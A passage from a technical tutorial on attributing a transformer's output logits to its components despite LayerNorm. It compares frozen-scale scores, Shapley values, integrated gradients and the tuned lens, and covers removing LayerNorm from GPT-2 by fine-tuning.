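The scores sum to the logit of 6 in both orders, and so does their average. Computing them requires a value for the empty stream. The formula gives 0 because the numerator is zero and $\epsilon$ keeps the divisor above zero. Without $\epsilon$ the value would be 0/0, which is undefined, and we would have to choose one.

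Among the methods whose scores sum to the logit, this one assigns $b$ part of the effect of enlarging the scale, rather than assigning all of it to whichever component came last. It is therefore suited to dividing a logit among components that share a divisor. Exact calculation is infeasible for a real model, as GPT-2 Small's roughly 160 components have more than $10^{47}$ subsets, but sampling is practical. A researcher can draw a thousand random orders, add the recorded outputs in each order and note how the logit changes at every step. No layer has to run again, and the sampled scores sum exactly to the logit because the changes within each order do.

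A more serious difficulty is that most of these partial sums are unlike any stream the model produces. The normalization scales even a tiny vector up to full size. Suppose a neuron writes $(0.02, 0)$ in a stream with 160 components and the same final total. Its frozen-scale score for A is 0.04. Alone in the stream, it would give A a logit of nearly 10. It comes first in one of every 160 orders, so this case adds 0.06 to its average. Replacing absent components with their average outputs, instead of removing them, avoids these near-empty streams. The scores then sum to the difference between the logit on this text and the logit of the average stream.

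A cheaper way to add components is to grow them all together, from nothing to full size, and accumulate the gradient on the way. This is the method of integrated gradients, and a starting point of zero is a common choice. At a normalization it fails in an instructive way. While the whole stream grows from zero, its direction stays the same, so the logit should stay the same as well. But a short stream turns easily, and the gradient for each component is inversely proportional to the stream's length. Its total from zero would be infinite if $\epsilon$ didn't stop the division near the origin. Carrying out the integral gives, to a very good approximation,

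$$\mathrm{IG}(c) = Lp + K\,g(c), \qquad K = \ln\frac{2\,\sigma(r)}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}$$

The gradient scores $g(c)$ sum to zero and the fractions $p$ sum to 1, so the total is $L$. The individual scores depend on $K$, and hence on $\epsilon$. In the two-entry model, an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001 gives $a$ a score of 31.8 and $b$ a score of −25.8. With an $\epsilon$ ten times smaller, the scores become 36.2 and −30.2, although the logit changes by only about two millionths. The scores would therefore be determined by a constant meant to prevent division by zero. Starting the path from the embedding or an average stream keeps it away from the origin and solves this problem.

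### Correcting the projection with a learned map

All these methods read a component's output with the final readout direction, as if nothing happened to it in between. For an early head that is often a poor assumption. Gema and colleagues tried a correction in July 2026, using the tuned lens. A tuned lens is a set of learned maps, one for each layer, that turn the stream at layer $\ell$ into $A_\ell r + b_\ell$. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the unembedding of the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. A head in layer $\ell$ then gets the score

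$$w_t \cdot A_\ell\, c$$

where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. The vector $b_\ell$ drops out because they compare what a head takes from the relevant sentence with what it takes from the rest of the text.

A researcher can also train a large matrix for every layer and use these matrices to look for early outputs that later layers usually turn towards a token. Training them takes a lot of compute, but scoring then takes the same amount as it does without them. The resulting scores don't sum to the logit.

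Gema and colleagues list three things that the plain projection misses: the rescaling, later attention that strengthens or cancels the output, and later MLPs that transform it nonlinearly. They say the lens accounts for the first two, which is somewhat overstated. $A_\ell$ is the same for every text, while scales and attention patterns vary between texts, so the lens can correct only for their typical effect.

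Their results are mixed. In Gemma-3-27B, both kinds of score put most of the important heads in layers 35 to 60, and the lens added two heads in layer 11 that the plain projection had ranked low. This was the only model where their plain scores had done worse than ranking heads by attention alone. Disabling the 20 heads with the highest plain scores left answer quality (measured by ROUGE-L, the overlap with the correct answer) at 0.369, compared with 0.118 for the top 20 by attention. The lens closed much of this gap when they disabled many heads, but when they disabled only a few, disabling those chosen by the plain projection reduced answer quality more. The two sets of scores also differed about a hundredfold in size, so they can be used to rank heads, but they can't both be logit contributions.

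A linear map can't detect a head whose output matters only after an MLP has transformed it. To find such heads, Gema and colleagues patched one head at a time in two models, which required an extra run for every head and trial. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads matched those from the plain scores in Qwen3-8B, and only three of ten did in Gemma-3-12B.

### Studying a model without LayerNorm

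The remaining option is to change the model so that its final normalization uses a constant scale. The logit is then linear in the residual stream, and a component's frozen-scale score, direct effect, gradient score and Shapley value are all equal.

Simply replacing the LayerNorm scale with a constant breaks a trained model. When Heimersheim (2024) did this to all the LayerNorms of GPT-2 Small at once, in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, the loss stayed above 20 or became NaN. Removing them one at a time, with some training in between, worked, and the whole procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 GPU.

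Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replace each LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(r) = \gamma \odot \frac{r - \mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over the tokens in a batch at the moment of replacement and never changes afterwards. The order of removal is:

1. The normalizations before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last.
2. Those before the attention heads. Here the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, get separate normalizations from the values, which determine what it copies, because separate removal is more stable.
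3. The final normalization.

The loss jumps after a removal, most of all for the MLPs, and the model gets some steps to recover before the next one. An additional penalty,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\bigr]$$

pushes the scales at the final normalization towards a common value $\hat\sigma$, so that a constant fits all positions reasonably well. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

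These are the losses on their filtered version of The Pile:

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The models without LayerNorm score 0.03 to 0.1 worse than the original, partly because they were fine-tuned on different text. Compared with the control that kept its LayerNorms, the gap is 0.01 to 0.06, and almost nothing for GPT-2 Large. Longer training didn't close this gap. Heimersheim estimates that a GPT-2 Small with about a fifth fewer parameters would score 0.05 worse.

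On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but a handful of sequences produce enormous losses that raise its mean to 130. These losses likely occur because a constant scale removes the ceiling that the final normalization puts on every logit, so an unusual token can push the logits as high as the size of the residual stream allows.

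GPT-2 with LayerNorm removed is an imperfect stand-in for the original because it differs internally in several ways. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm stays around 300 to 500, without its usual jump. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. The confidence neurons no longer have any effect, and the predictions are overconfident. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution, and Heimersheim left open whether findings would carry over. A researcher who finds a circuit in the altered model should confirm it in the original. This work covers only GPT-2, so it provides no stand-in for newer models.

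Heimersheim also concluded more broadly that treating the scale as constant during an analysis probably doesn't hide much that matters, since a model can learn to do without LayerNorm so easily. This inference is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning lets the other weights take over whatever the scales were doing, while someone analyzing the original model has to explain the computation it actually performs, including the role of its confidence neurons.

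### Is LayerNorm the culprit?

In Baroni and colleagues' experiment with the missing-name prompts, removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching's estimates more accurate. Many researchers had expected it to help this method too. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" because the gradient is zero for a swap that changes the stream along its own direction. The test was demanding because it swapped the whole stream, and attribution patching was already known to do badly on such swaps.

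Direct effects differ because the normalization is the only nonlinear step between the final residual stream and the logits, so removing it removes all of the error there. A gradient from an earlier layer also passes through attention softmaxes and MLPs, and if it approximates those poorly, it will be wrong however the scale is treated.

However, the experiment doesn't prove that LayerNorm contributes nothing. Without normalization, attention and MLP layers receive inputs whose size varies more, which could make their nonlinearities harder to predict. This might have cancelled out a gain from removing LayerNorm.

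### Which method for which question

The table gives each method's scores for $a$ and $b$ where the two-entry model defines them. Sums exclude the bias terms, and the compute listed is what each method needs after one ordinary run of the model.

| Question | Method | $a$, $b$ | Sum of scores | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the logit divide up, given the scale in this run? | Frozen scale | 6, 0 | The logit | One dot product per component |
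| What would the logit be without this output in the final stream? | Recomputed scale, zero replacement | 6, −4 | No fixed value | Two more numbers per component |
| What does the part specific to this text do? | Recomputed scale, mean replacement | Depends on the averages | No fixed value | Average outputs from reference texts |
| How sensitive is the logit to a small change in this output? | Gradient through the normalization | 3.84, −3.84 | Zero | One short backward pass |
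| How did the parts of one layer change the logit lens reading? | Path-averaged gradient | 10, −4 if the stream starts as $a$ | Final logit, with the starting reading counted | About 16 gradients per layer |
| How can the components share the logit and the effect on the scale? | Shapley value | 8, −2 | The logit | Many sampled orders |
| Which early outputs do later layers usually turn towards a token? | Tuned lens | Not defined | No fixed value | Training one map per layer |
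| How does a similar model work when the scale is constant? | LayerNorm removal | Not defined | The altered model's logit | Fine-tuning, then checks in the original |
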